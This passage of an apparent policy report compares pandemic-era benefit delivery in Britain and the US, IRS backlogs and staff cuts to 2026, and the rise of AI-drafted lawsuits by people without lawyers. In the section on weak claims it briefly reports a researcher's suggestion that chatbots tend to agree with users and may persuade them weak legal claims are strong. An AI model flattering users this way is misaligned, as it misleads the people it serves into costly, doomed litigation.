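The Department for Work and Pensions' *Annual Report and Accounts 2020-21* (2021) reports that 91% of new claimants received their money on time and in full between March and October 2020. The number of people on Universal Credit nearly doubled, from 3 million in March to 5.9 million in December. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), the chair of the Commons Work and Pensions Committee, a frequent critic of the system, said it "has passed the test of this year".

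The 91% figure is hard to compare with American ones because "on time" means something different in Britain. A Universal Credit claimant waits at least five weeks for a first payment by design, so a payment after 35 days counts as on time there, while one after 30 days counts as late in the United States. In four states that the inspector general studied, 86% of claimants under Pandemic Unemployment Assistance had their money within 30 days, so at least that share would have been paid on time by the British standard. DWP made about 1.5 million advances to cover the wait, most of them within 72 hours. These were loans, which claimants repaid out of later benefits.

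### The bill for fraud and error

Each year DWP uses a sample of claims to estimate how much it has overpaid. The 2021–22 rate comes from Civil Service World's *DWP overpaid £8.5bn in benefits last year, annual accounts reveal*, and the other figures come from the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

| Financial year | Universal Credit overpayments | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
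| 2019–20 | £1.7 billion | 9.4% |
| 2020–21 | £5.5 billion | 14.5% |
| 2021–22 | £5.9 billion | 14.7% |
| 2024–25 | £6.4 billion | 9.7% |
| 2025–26 | £6.7 billion | 8.5% |

DWP attributed about a third of the first year's £3.8 billion increase in overpayments, £1.3 billion, to the checks it had eased. It attributed £1.9 billion to the growth in claims and £650 million to a larger share of complicated claims, such as those from the self-employed. Almost a tenth of Universal Credit spending was already being overpaid, so doubling the number of claimants would have been expensive even with every check in place.

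The overpayment rate matters more than the total overpaid, which has kept growing because Universal Credit has absorbed older benefits. If the rate had stayed at its 2019–20 level of 9.4%, DWP would have overpaid about £2 billion less in each of the first two pandemic years. The rate did not fall below that level until 2025–26.

DWP had in effect moved its queue from paying claims to checking them. Its backlog of compliance cases peaked at 750,000 in 2020–21, and 927,000 Universal Credit cases had missed the normal verification. It estimated it needed at least 3,000 more staff to tackle fraud and error, and it did not plan to review 433,000 claims that had already ended. Organised criminals had also been claiming in other people's names, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work and Pensions Accounts 2020-21*. Britain kept its payments on time, but its error rate took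 six years to recover, longer than most accounts of its success allow for.

### Why the two systems fared so differently

American states dropped checks as Britain did, so dropping them does not by itself explain why Britain did better. The states waived waiting weeks and job-search rules and accepted self-certification. From April to June 2020, the Labor Department also let them suspend the routine sampling that measures wrong payments, so that the investigators could process claims. The inspector general objected that nobody had analysed whether this would help enough to justify it. The department called it common sense, because the investigators were among the few people who could decide claims without training. That is a fair defence, but the department had no estimate of the error rate in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance until August 2023.

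According to GAO, the share of US unemployment benefits paid wrongly rose from 9.2% in fiscal 2020 to 18.9% in fiscal 2021. The US definition of a wrong payment is wider than the British one, but American losses were proportionally at least as large as Britain's, and payments were still late. Dropping checks speeds up payment only if little else remains to be decided. Universal Credit depends mainly on a household's income and costs, which DWP can accept provisionally and correct later. US states still had to determine why each claimant's job had ended, and federal law entitles claimants to notice and a chance to reply before they are refused.

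Britain's national staffing gave it a clearer advantage. DWP and its associated bodies had about 85,000 staff in March 2021, and DWP could move 10,000 people to one benefit under one set of rules. This worked because DWP had first simplified the task. An American agency with 873 employees could borrow staff only from other departments in its own state, where people did not know unemployment law. Federal helpers had added little to the state disability offices for much the same reason.

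Britain also kept its rules mostly unchanged. DWP's top official told MPs in March 2020 that big changes to Universal Credit, such as faster first payments, were not feasible with so many claims, and ministers mainly raised the amounts. In the United States, Congress created three programmes, one of them for people the states had never covered. The Labor Department has said that launching a new benefit would normally take at least 30 months, even if done quickly. The states made their first payments in 25 to 50 days on average. Repeated changes to the federal guidance then forced some of them to revisit claims they had already handled. The states did better than the timeliness figures suggest, given what Congress asked of them.

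Britain's surge in claims was also smaller. Its furlough scheme subsidised wages so that employers could keep people on the payroll, which kept many of them off benefits. DWP processed 2.5 million new claims between mid-March and early July 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Universal Credit claims could cost DWP as much as the benefits*. That is between four and five times the normal rate, compared with 12 to 34 times over three months in GAO's six states. Universal Credit might have failed under Michigan's load.

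Federal law does not explain all the variation in how promptly American states paid unemployment benefits. Rhode Island had the same federal rules and new benefits as other states, and it made 95% of first payments on time in the second quarter of 2020. Four of the other five states in the inspector general's sample made between 59% and 86% on time. Rhode Island is small, which may have made it easier to manage, but its record is a reason to doubt that late payments in America were unavoidable.

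Automating simple claims quickly and having many staff who can be moved seem the parts of the British response most likely to work in a surge caused by AI. Paying first and checking later is harder to copy. A benefits office can do this because it can correct the next monthly payment, but a tribunal cannot easily give a provisional judgment against an employer and take the money back a year later. Even DWP has sought to recover only about a tenth of what it estimates it overpaid.

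## The US tax agency, 2020 to 2026: backlog, new money and staff cuts

The pandemic left the IRS with millions of tax returns it could not process. In 2022 Congress approved $79.4 billion for the agency over nine years. By January 2026 the IRS had lost more than a quarter of its staff. GAO, the tax inspector general's office (TIGTA) and the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers, reported on the agency throughout this period.

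Office closures, stimulus payments and new tax credits caused the surge, and new technology played little part. The IRS also entered the pandemic with less capacity than it once had. Its budget had fallen by a fifth in real terms between fiscal 2010 and 2019, according to GAO's *2022 Tax Filing* (2022).

### Paper returns and phone calls, 2020 to 2022

The IRS usually processes an error-free electronic return in less than a day, but staff have to open, sort and type in paper returns. The agency began the 2021 filing season with about 8 million returns left over from 2020 and ended the year with 10.5 million, 7.9 million of them on paper. The backlog peaked in June 2022 at 19.1 million, including 15.3 million paper returns that had arrived that year.

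The new tax credits made returns harder to process and delayed them. In 2021 the IRS held back about 35 million returns for staff to review by hand, mainly because of errors in claims for the credits. For the 2022 season it built software to correct the most common errors. By late September the software had handled 12.9 million returns, correcting in days errors that had taken staff months. The IRS had it working within about a year of the problem, before it had managed to recruit enough people.

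The phones were worse. These figures come from GAO's *2023 Tax Filing* (2024).

| Filing season | Calls received | Calls answered by staff | Share answered by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 40.0 million | 10.4 million | 26% |
| 2020 | 61.1 million | 9.7 million | 16% |
| 2021 | 195.1 million | 11.0 million | 6% |
| 2022 | 63.7 million | 4.6 million | 7% |
| 2023 | 25.9 million | 7.7 million | 30% |

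Recorded and automated lines answered many of the other calls. The 2020 and 2021 seasons also ran longer than usual, so the totals are not strictly comparable.

The 195 million calls overstate how many people needed help. In about 160 million of them, the caller gave up, heard a busy signal or was cut off, and many of those people must have tried again. IRS officials later said the total fell so far in 2023 partly because there were fewer repeat calls. People also write again or phone when the IRS is late to answer their letters. The backlog therefore caused part of the surge, and that part disappeared when service improved.

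The IRS uses the same staff to answer phones and letters. In December 2021, 99 members of Congress urged it to clear the old returns and mail, and in February 2022 it moved 9,600 of its 14,900 phone staff to letters. Unanswered letters and account adjustments fell from 8.1 million in January to 5.5 million in September, but phone service got much worse. Staff answered about 16% of calls in the 2022 season, compared with about 80% in 2018. These figures are generous because the agency's measure, the "level of service", counts only callers whom its system routes to a person and leaves out those who hang up before joining the queue.

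Delays also cost the Treasury money, because the IRS generally owes interest on refunds it pays more than 45 days after the filing deadline. It paid about $3.5 billion in interest in fiscal 2022. Some of that came from retroactive tax cuts rather than slow processing, but the total exceeded the $3.2 billion that Congress approved in August 2022 for nine years of taxpayer services.

### From the 2022 grant to the 2023 season

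Congress had already given the IRS about $3.1 billion in emergency funds in fiscal 2020 and 2021, and in July 2022 the agency had still not committed about $800 million of it. Hiring limited the agency more than money did. By October 2021 it had recruited 125 of the 4,300 phone staff it needed for the next filing season, and recruits need 10 to 15 weeks of training before they can take calls.

In late February 2022 the government's personnel office let the IRS make job offers on the spot. For clerks and tax examiners, this cut the average time to hire from 167 days to 50. But the tax filing season had begun a month earlier, and about 95% of the people hired this way started work after it ended.

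The Inflation Reduction Act, signed in August 2022, provided the $79.4 billion. It set aside $45.6 billion for enforcement, $25.3 billion for running costs, $4.8 billion for new systems and $0.5 billion for administering energy tax credits. Taxpayer services, which include the phones, received $3.2 billion, or 4% of the total.

In September 2022 the Treasury Secretary promised 5,000 new phone staff and an 85% level of service for the 2023 season. Hutzler (2023), in *IRS expects better tax season service thanks to Inflation Reduction Act funding*, reports that the Treasury's deputy secretary said in January that the agency had hired them. Between January and late April 2023 the level of service was 85%, and the average wait fell from 28 minutes to 3. The Treasury Department's *Filing Season 2023 Report Card* credits the new money for the improvement. It gives the level of service as 87% because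 it counts from a later start date.

The IRS had new staff at work five months after the grant and finished a much better season after eight. Among the other US agencies in this record, only the states that hired temporary staff for unemployment claims turned a large grant into service at least as fast. But the IRS had a head start, because it had met its goal of hiring 4,300 phone staff by May 2022, three months before the Act, and already had permission to hire quickly. Counted from the start of the pandemic in March 2020, the capacity lag was 34 months.

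The new money paid for about 10,500 of the 37,000 full-time posts in taxpayer services in fiscal 2023. Without it or a replacement, the IRS would have had about 26,500 of these posts, roughly the number it had in 2021.

It is less clear how much of the better phone service came from extra staff. Phone staff spent 42% of their hours on calls in the 2022 season and 65% in 2023. Even with no new staff, that change would have raised the hours spent on calls by 55%, while the number of calls answered rose by 65%. Callers also made 60% fewer calls, so the 85% level of service required fewer answered calls than the 80% level in 2018.

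The switch delayed replies to people who wrote to the IRS. In April 2023 the agency had 7.4 million letters and account adjustments waiting, compared with about 2 million before the pandemic, and 61% were late. GAO's *2025 Tax Filing* (2026) found the backlog still above its pre-pandemic level at the end of fiscal 2025, and the agency had no plan to reduce it.

The improvement in paper returns was more solid. PBS (2023), citing the Taxpayer Advocate Service, reported that unprocessed paper returns fell from 13.3 million at the end of the 2022 season to 2.6 million a year later. The average time to process a paper individual return fell from 51 days to 8. The extra staff, the expiry of the pandemic credits and the continuing move to electronic filing all helped.

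Rapid hiring may have reduced quality. The share of phone answers that the IRS judged correct fell from 91% to 89%. Reviewers found mistakes in 15.5% of the processing work they checked in 2023, up from 12.6% in 2020, though the rise began before most of the new staff arrived.

### The Employee Retention Credit

The IRS faced a second surge, largely from bulk filing, while it was clearing the first. Congress created the Employee Retention Credit in March 2020 for employers who kept paying their staff despite a government order restricting their business or a sharp fall in sales. It was worth up to $26,000 per employee over 2020 and 2021. Employers could claim it years later by amending their payroll tax returns, mostly on paper.

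Promoters advertised the credit heavily, told many ineligible firms that they qualified, and often took a share of the refund. They operated much like the Dutch firms that contested property valuations, but each claim could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The IRS warned employers about the promoters in October 2022. On 14 September 2023 it stopped processing new claims. By then it had received about 3.6 million, and more than 600,000 were still waiting to be processed.

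The halt gave the agency time to review more than 1 million claims, worth about $86 billion, and it published the results in June 2024. Between 10% and 20% showed clear signs of error, 60% to 70% had warning signs that called for further checks, and 10% to 20% looked low-risk. In August it said it had sent 28,000 refusals, which it estimated would prevent up to $5 billion in improper payments. It also let employers withdraw doubtful claims without a penalty.

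But employers could still file during the halt, and in mid-2024 they were sending in about 17,000 claims a week. The queue more than doubled, to about 1.4 million. The halt kept the Treasury from paying bad claims quickly, but the IRS still had to decide every claim.

Employers with valid claims also had to wait. The IRS rated 100,000 to 200,000 of the claims it had reviewed as low-risk. Even for claims filed before the halt, it doubled its target processing time from 90 days to 180. Some refusals were wrong. The IRS defended more than 90% of them, so up to 2,800 may have been mistaken, and employers who were wrongly refused had to appeal. In June 2025, 21 months after the halt began, the National Taxpayer Advocate was still raising concerns about delays in these claims, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2025).

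Congress then reduced the backlog by retroactively disallowing some claims. The House version of the 2025 tax bill would have barred payment of claims filed after 31 January 2024, PBS reported. The law enacted that July applied the bar only to credits for the third and fourth quarters of 2021. Employers had been entitled to claim those credits until April 2025, so some lost valid claims they had filed on time. The law came nearly three years after the agency first warned about promoters.

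### Cancelled funds and the departures of 2025

Congress began to take back the 2022 grant within a year. It cancelled $1.4 billion in June 2023, about $20 billion in March 2024 and about $20 billion more in March 2025, almost all of it from enforcement. It left the $3.2 billion for taxpayer services, but the IRS spent $889 million of that in fiscal 2023. At that rate the money would run out in less than four years, well before 2031.

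From January 2025 the administration offered federal employees months of paid leave if they agreed to resign, as well as early retirement and lump-sum payments. TIGTA's *Snapshot Report* (2026) counts 31,273 departures from the IRS in the year to January 2026, about 30% of its workforce. After about 2,000 hires, the net loss was 28%. Taxpayer Services lost 11,330 people, and the technology department lost 29% of its staff and transferred others to different work. Many of those who left were experienced, and the IRS lost 40% of its employees aged 55 or over.

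Taxpayers noticed little effect from the staff cuts in the 2025 filing season because the IRS made filing-season staff who had accepted resignation offers stay until it ended. The agency answered about 9 million calls, about as many as in 2024. The cuts took effect after the season. The number of phone staff fell by 22% during 2025, and the replacements had less experience than the people who had left, according to Accounting Today's *Taxpayer Advocate foresees tax season challenges at IRS*.

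In less than a year, the IRS lost some of the capacity it had taken nearly three years to build, and it tried to reverse some of the losses. It invited 1,262 people who had accepted a resignation offer to come back, and 422 had returned by January 2026. It also filled 2,287 jobs in Taxpayer Services from September 2025, 590 of them with existing employees.

### The 2026 filing season

A new hiring process made the staff shortage worse, because the two main filing-season units now needed the Treasury's approval to recruit and to choose candidates. By late February 2026 the unit that processes returns had filled 800 of its 1,900 approved posts, and the unit that handles phones and letters had filled 2,300 of 3,500, according to TIGTA's *Interim Results of the 2026 Filing Season* (2026).

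In February the agency filled some of the gaps by moving 1,173 employees from other parts of the IRS into Taxpayer Services without asking for volunteers. More than half held senior grades and kept their pay while doing jobs that normally rank far lower. About 800 borrowed employees, mostly from the personnel and technology departments, began an 11-week course on amended returns, so they could not help until May, after the filing deadline. Moving technology staff was unfortunate, since paper returns were piling up partly because the IRS had not finished the programming for them until mid-February.

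In June 2025 the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) warned that the cuts could jeopardise the filing season, but the season went better than it had feared. The IRS processed nearly 139 million individual returns and implemented extensive tax law changes, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). About 98% of the returns were electronic, and most went through without anyone at the agency looking at them.

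People whose cases needed a member of staff fared worse:

- Staff answered 21% of all calls, down from 25% a year earlier, and the average wait rose from 8 minutes to 14. These figures cover all the agency's lines, including debt collection.
- On the line for people whose returns the IRS had held on suspicion of identity theft, staff answered 19% of calls.
- More than 1 million taxpayers received their refunds late, after an average wait of about five and a half weeks.
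- Victims of identity theft waited about 20 months for the agency to resolve their cases, and more than half a million cases were pending.

The IRS had lowered its phone level-of-service goal from 85% to 70%, and it achieved 73%. The Taxpayer Advocate Service had recommended a modest reduction and defended the result. To meet the high targets, the IRS had put so many staff on the phones that they spent over a million hours a year waiting for calls while letters piled up. This supports the view that what happened in 2023 was partly a choice to favour callers over people who write.

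Figures in the TIGTA report suggest that the change helped. At the end of February 2026 the IRS had about 2.4 million individual returns, amended returns and letters in its main processing queues, up from 2.2 million a year earlier. The increase came entirely from paper returns, which late programming had held up. The other queues shrank from about 1.86 million to 1.74 million, even though the agency had far fewer staff. The main queues were still well above their normal length. In December 2025 they had been 129% above their pre-pandemic level, which TIGTA (2026) attributed to the staff cuts and that autumn's government shutdown.

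### Signs of AI in returns, claims and letters

The official accounts of the 2026 filing season attribute its delays to staffing, late programming and the end of most paper refund cheques. They do not attribute the delays to taxpayers using AI. TIGTA's review describes AI as a tool that helps phone staff look up the agency's rules.

The volumes do not suggest a surge in demand either. The IRS had received 2% fewer individual returns by the end of February than a year earlier, and calls over the whole season fell from 50.2 million to 48.1 million. It had slightly fewer letters and amended returns waiting than in 2025. The number of returns its filters held for possible identity theft nearly doubled, to 1.3 million, but managers said the filters had held unusually few in 2025 and that the number had returned to normal.

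These counts could still miss a moderate rise in AI-written filing. The number of letters waiting depends on how fast staff answer them as well as how many arrive, and the IRS had moved staff from phones to letters. The counts also don't record letter length. Longer letters with more legal arguments would slow staff down, but so would the loss of experienced people in 2026. Separating the two effects would require the IRS to publish how many letters it receives and how much staff time each one takes.

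## Filings written with AI, 2023 to 2026: how much demand has risen

The US federal courts publish better records of demand than the IRS does. They log every civil case, every document and order in it, and whether each side has a lawyer. The public can also read most complaints, the documents that begin a suit. Researchers can therefore measure AI's effect on demand more closely in these courts than at most public bodies.

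### More people suing without a lawyer

Suing in a US federal court without a lawyer has always been hard. The complaint must show that the court has the power to hear the case, and it must state enough facts to survive an early motion to dismiss. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 onwards, excluding prisoners' suits and mass product litigation. Until 2022, about 11% of these cases had a self-represented party.

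| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party | Share of civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (yearly average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

The 2025 figure is 79% above the earlier average. Cases with lawyers on both sides also rose a little, so self-represented cases made up 59% of the growth in civil filings.

Nearly all of the extra cases came from self-represented plaintiffs. They filed about 19,700 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from about 4,650 to 3,896. Plaintiffs can choose whether to sue, while defendants have to respond, so a tool that makes suing easier should affect plaintiffs most. In 80 of the 94 federal districts, the 2025 count was at least as high as in any year from 2005 to 2022.

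Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared about 2.8 million filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of the filings before that date and 16.9% after it. Both studies use the same federal database, so their agreement confirms the size of the rise but does not help to explain it. The share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. After the release it grew by about 3 points a year, with no immediate jump, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. People took up chatbots over time, which would produce a gradual rise like this, but so would a slow change in the economy.

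Some of these plaintiffs may have filed on their own instead of hiring a lawyer, which adds no cases to a court's docket. Cohen-Sasson found that represented filings fell by about 1,000 per quarter, while self-represented filings rose by about 2,300. Even if every missing represented case had become a self-represented one, more than half of the rise in self-represented filings would still be new suits.

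So far the extra cases are a modest addition to the courts' total load. The 18,280 cases above the earlier average come to about 27 per district judgeship, compared with 589 filings per judgeship in 2025. But self-represented cases need more attention than most, because judges must read the filings generously and often explain procedures that a lawyer would know.

### More cases and longer cases

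To measure how much work each case takes, Shah and Levy counted the entries in its docket, the log of filings, orders and hearings. They used 46 million entries and reported results for the 54 districts that publish full logs.

Recent cases are hard to compare with older ones because many are still open. Suppose half of all cases last 6 months and half last 18, so the average is 12 months. Among cases filed 8 months ago, only the short ones have ended. A researcher who averaged the finished cases would get 6 months and wrongly conclude that courts had become twice as fast.

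Shah and Levy avoid this error by following every case for only its first 180 days. Their data end on 31 December 2025, so they drop any case filed less than 180 days before that date. They calculate the share of cases that end within 180 days, for example, out of all the remaining cases. This method cannot show how slower cases end. Windows of 90, 270 and 365 days gave similar results for how long cases take.

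In the second quarter of 2025, the latest that the method could cover, self-represented cases generated 158% more early docket entries per court than before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 ÷ 1.38 = 1.87). Additional cases contributed more to the increase than longer ones did. The increase averaged 64% over the whole period since ChatGPT, so most of it is recent.

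Early docket entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 per case to 22.5. This increase is smaller than the one in self-represented cases, but it adds more entries overall because there are about five times as many represented cases. If the 54 districts and that one quarter are typical, represented cases now generate about 1.1 million more early entries a year, and self-represented cases about 570,000 more. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are also using AI to write more, though their data do not show this directly. Docket entries are a crude measure of a judge's time, since a scheduling notice counts as much as a 40-page motion.

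The extra activity has not yet made self-represented cases slower to finish. The share that ended within 180 days was about the same in fiscal 2023 to 2025 as in 2015 to 2019, though delays may be growing among cases that take years.

### Detecting AI text in complaints

To find out whether people were using AI to write complaints, Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026 from a public archive. The sample covered both represented and self-represented plaintiffs. They ran the complaints through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

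The 18% represents 36 complaints, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 13% to 24%. The archive underrepresents complaints by people without lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and researchers upload most of its documents. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher.

Cohen-Sasson applied a simpler test to 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, all of them civil rights suits or suits in a mixed category called "other statutory". The test scored each complaint on three features of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so the study subtracted the share of earlier complaints that scored equally high. After this subtraction, 13.9% of freely drafted complaints looked AI-written, compared with 4.3% of those on the courts' standard forms.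 Stricter and looser cut-offs gave 10% to 15% for the freely drafted ones.

The results of both tests can change enormously with the threshold the researcher sets. In November 2026, Stanford University researchers published a study of complaints in four US state courts, summarised in *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* by the university's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and repeats a lot of standard text, which gives a detector less evidence, and companies may not have trained their detectors on it.

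To choose the right setting, a researcher needs documents whose origin is known. People almost certainly wrote the filings from before ChatGPT. For the AI side, the Stanford team used cases in which judges had reprimanded someone for citing court decisions that do not exist, a mistake typical of chatbots. The researcher Damien Charlotin's worldwide database of such cases held more than 1,200 by April 2026, about 800 of them from US courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). The Stanford team used nearly 1,000 filings with fake citations, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). It then estimated what share of new filings resembled these more than the ones from before ChatGPT.

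A made-up example shows why this sort of calibration helps. Suppose that at a strict setting a detector flags 60% of the fake-citation filings, 10% of the old filings and 30% of the new ones. If 40% of the new filings are AI-written, the detector should flag 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% of them, as it does. At a loose setting it might flag 95% of the fake-citation filings, 50% of the old ones and 68% of the new ones. The share of new filings flagged has more than doubled, but the calibrated estimate is still 40%, because 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68%.

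The Stanford team used its calibrated method and found signs of AI in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints it examined from 2026, up from near zero in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures leave out debt-collection suits. Focal News reports that the share among self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while the share among lawyers was about a third. Santa Clara County contains much of Silicon Valley, so its residents may well use AI more than people elsewhere.

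These estimates are probably too low for the courts studied. People who leave fake citations in their filings usually haven't checked them carefully, and someone who edits a chatbot's draft would produce text that looks less like those filings.

The calibration also answers part of a criticism of Shah and Levy. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objected that nobody had tested Pangram on legal text, and that such detectors wrongly flag second-language writers and miss paraphrased AI text. The first objection was sound, because the Stanford researchers found that Pangram either failed on court filings or needed extensive tuning. But after calibrating it for legal text, they found more AI writing than Shah and Levy had, although in different courts. Comparing with older filings also deals with most of the problem of second-language writers, as long as the mix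 of people filing has not changed much. Shah and Levy had a similar safeguard, and the single false alarm among their 800 older complaints suggests that their setting rarely flags human writing. Their sample was also broader than Georgetown Law describes, because it included complaints by lawyers. Paraphrased AI text remains a problem for both studies and makes their estimates too low.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

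A person who would have sued anyway may use a chatbot to write the complaint, so AI text in 72% of a group's complaints does not mean that AI caused any of those suits.

Shah and Levy point out that ChatGPT became available to every internet user at once, which left no group without AI to compare against. They can only compare the present with the past, so they do not claim that AI caused the rise, only that the rise is hard to explain without it. Their conclusion is less cautious and calls the increase "technology-driven".

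Georgetown Law argues that other causes explain the rise in filings at least as well as AI does. Filings by people without lawyers began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. Federal agencies that used to sue on the public's behalf also pulled back in 2025. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or reversed 42 enforcement actions by October. People who can no longer rely on a regulator may sue for themselves.

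The figures in Shah and Levy's appendix, which are counted slightly differently from those in the table above, weaken the point about 2021. Self-represented cases made up 14.1% of the total in 2019, about 12.5% in 2020 and 2021, and 14.1% again in 2022, so the early rise was a recovery from the pandemic. The share then rose to 14.9% in 2023, 17.1% in 2024 and 19.9% in 2025.

Debt is also a weaker explanation than it looks. People who fall behind on their bills get sued, and many can't afford a lawyer, so growing debt should produce more self-represented defendants, but their number fell in the federal courts. Hardship can also lead people to sue, for example over a foreclosure or being fired. Georgetown Law notes that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis. But the recent rise is nearly twice as large, without a comparable crisis.

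The argument about federal enforcement is stronger, because about 55% of the rise above the long-run average came in fiscal 2025, and the new administration took office in the fourth month of that year. Immigration detention may also account for some of that year's increase. Shah and Levy say they excluded habeas cases, but their list of case types includes petitions by immigration detainees, which began to surge in 2025. Neither cause can explain the other 45%, which came earlier.

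Shah and Levy found that self-representation grew mainly in types of case where it was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and hardly at all in fields such as patents. They see this as a sign of AI, since a chatbot helps most when writing the complaint is the main part of the work. Georgetown Law replies that people who own patents are much richer than people facing foreclosure, so economic hardship would produce the same pattern. That is a fair objection, but the growth in docket entries is harder to attribute to hardship, which gives people more reason to sue but no obvious reason to file more documents in each case. Early entries per self-represented case rose by 48% in the types of case where self-representation was already common and stayed almost flat in the others.

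AI can also combine with other causes to raise demand, most clearly in Vermont. Self-represented filings in the federal court there rose from about 45 a year before 2022 to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all came from immigrants asking a judge to order US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for green cards and citizenship, to rule on an application that had been waiting, often for years. From 2023, online groups shared instructions for filing these suits without a lawyer in Vermont, because its court was small and quick. One widely shared guide told applicants to have Microsoft's Copilot draft the document and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. The agency's backlog had already given applicants a real grievance, and AI made it cheap for them to take it to court.

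Cohen-Sasson's figures allow a rough estimate of AI's share of the rise in self-represented filings across the federal courts. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, so the increase made up 35% of the later cases. The excess of AI-like writing was 9.8% of complaints, counting standard forms as well. If the test caught every AI-written complaint, and none of those suits would have been filed without AI, AI would explain about 28% of the rise.

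The true figure could be higher, because the test misses edited drafts and people who asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then filled in a court form by hand. It could also be lower, because some people who used AI would have sued anyway. The evidence does not support a precise number, but AI probably accounts for a substantial part of the rise and is unlikely to account for all of it.

Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings in state courts, which handle more than 90% of American civil cases, rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes. It suggests AI as a possible cause, although a researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that administrators did not know. AI probably does not explain most of that increase. ChatGPT was barely a year old at the end of 2023,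 and only 1% of the federal complaints sampled from that year contained AI text. Courts usually count debt-collection suits as contract cases, and companies were filing those in bulk long before ChatGPT.

### Weak claims and claims people could not bring before

For a court, any extra suit is extra work, but it matters to everyone else whether the new plaintiffs have good claims. Shah and Levy compared how self-represented cases ended, counting only those that finished within 180 days:

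| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

The number of cases roughly doubled and the mix of outcomes barely changed, so settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. That is about two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. As Georgetown Law points out, the small improvement in outcomes makes it harder to describe these plaintiffs simply as a burden.

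This resembles, in reverse, the effect of the British tribunal fees and the American prison litigation law, which cut the number of claims without raising the success rate. In the federal courts a barrier has fallen and the success rate has not dropped, so many of the people it kept out probably had claims about as good as those of people who already sued. The success rate is a crude measure, though, because a settlement can be worth $500 or $50,000, and the figures leave out slower cases, including those that reach trial.

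Cohen-Sasson found that, among freely drafted complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, those that looked AI-written contained 37% more legal citations per 1,000 words than the rest. But judges dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others, and their cases were more likely to end before the defendant answered. Plaintiffs who filed them won 6.4% of the time, against 8.4% for other plaintiffs, but the difference was not statistically significant.

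A likely reason is that federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. A chatbot can supply any number of citations, but it cannot supply those facts unless the plaintiff provides them. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which may persuade some people that a weak claim is strong.

But the study probably exaggerates the gap in dismissals. It compares only cases that have ended and, unlike Shah and Levy's, does not follow every case for the same length of time. AI-written complaints are newer on average because their share has been growing. Newer cases that have already ended are more likely to have ended early, and most early endings are dismissals.

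79% of the AI-style complaints came from people with no earlier lawsuit in the sample, compared with 70% of the other complaints. This makes it less likely that a few habitual litigants are behind the rise. The new plaintiffs do not seem to be mainly the poorest, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs whom courts excused from paying the filing fee fell from 42% before ChatGPT to 36% afterwards. This fall suggests that hardship is not the main cause of the rise, but it also means that AI may be helping the poorest people less than its advocates hoped.

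### Judges who find the filings easier to read

People without lawyers have often sent courts filings that were hard to follow, and judges had to work out what the complaint was before ruling on it. Judge Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, and many other judges find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* reports that Braswell has seen errors in some AI-assisted filings but can often follow the arguments better than when the litigant wrote alone.

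If AI shortens that work, it offsets some of the added demand. To offset an 87% rise in cases completely, the court would have to spend 47% less time on each case, which seems unlikely because early docket entries per case have risen by 38%. The judges' experience also concerns reading, and a clear complaint that cites nonexistent decisions still has to be checked line by line. No study has compared the time judges spend on AI-drafted filings with the time they spend on others, which would be better evidence than any count of documents.

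### Surges in other countries and services

Outside the US federal courts the evidence is broader but much weaker. Schmitz and colleagues searched for cases of agentic flooding in 13 areas of government, from benefits to planning, in 12 countries. They used AI models to search for and compile possible cases, and people checked the results. To be included, a case had to pass three tests:

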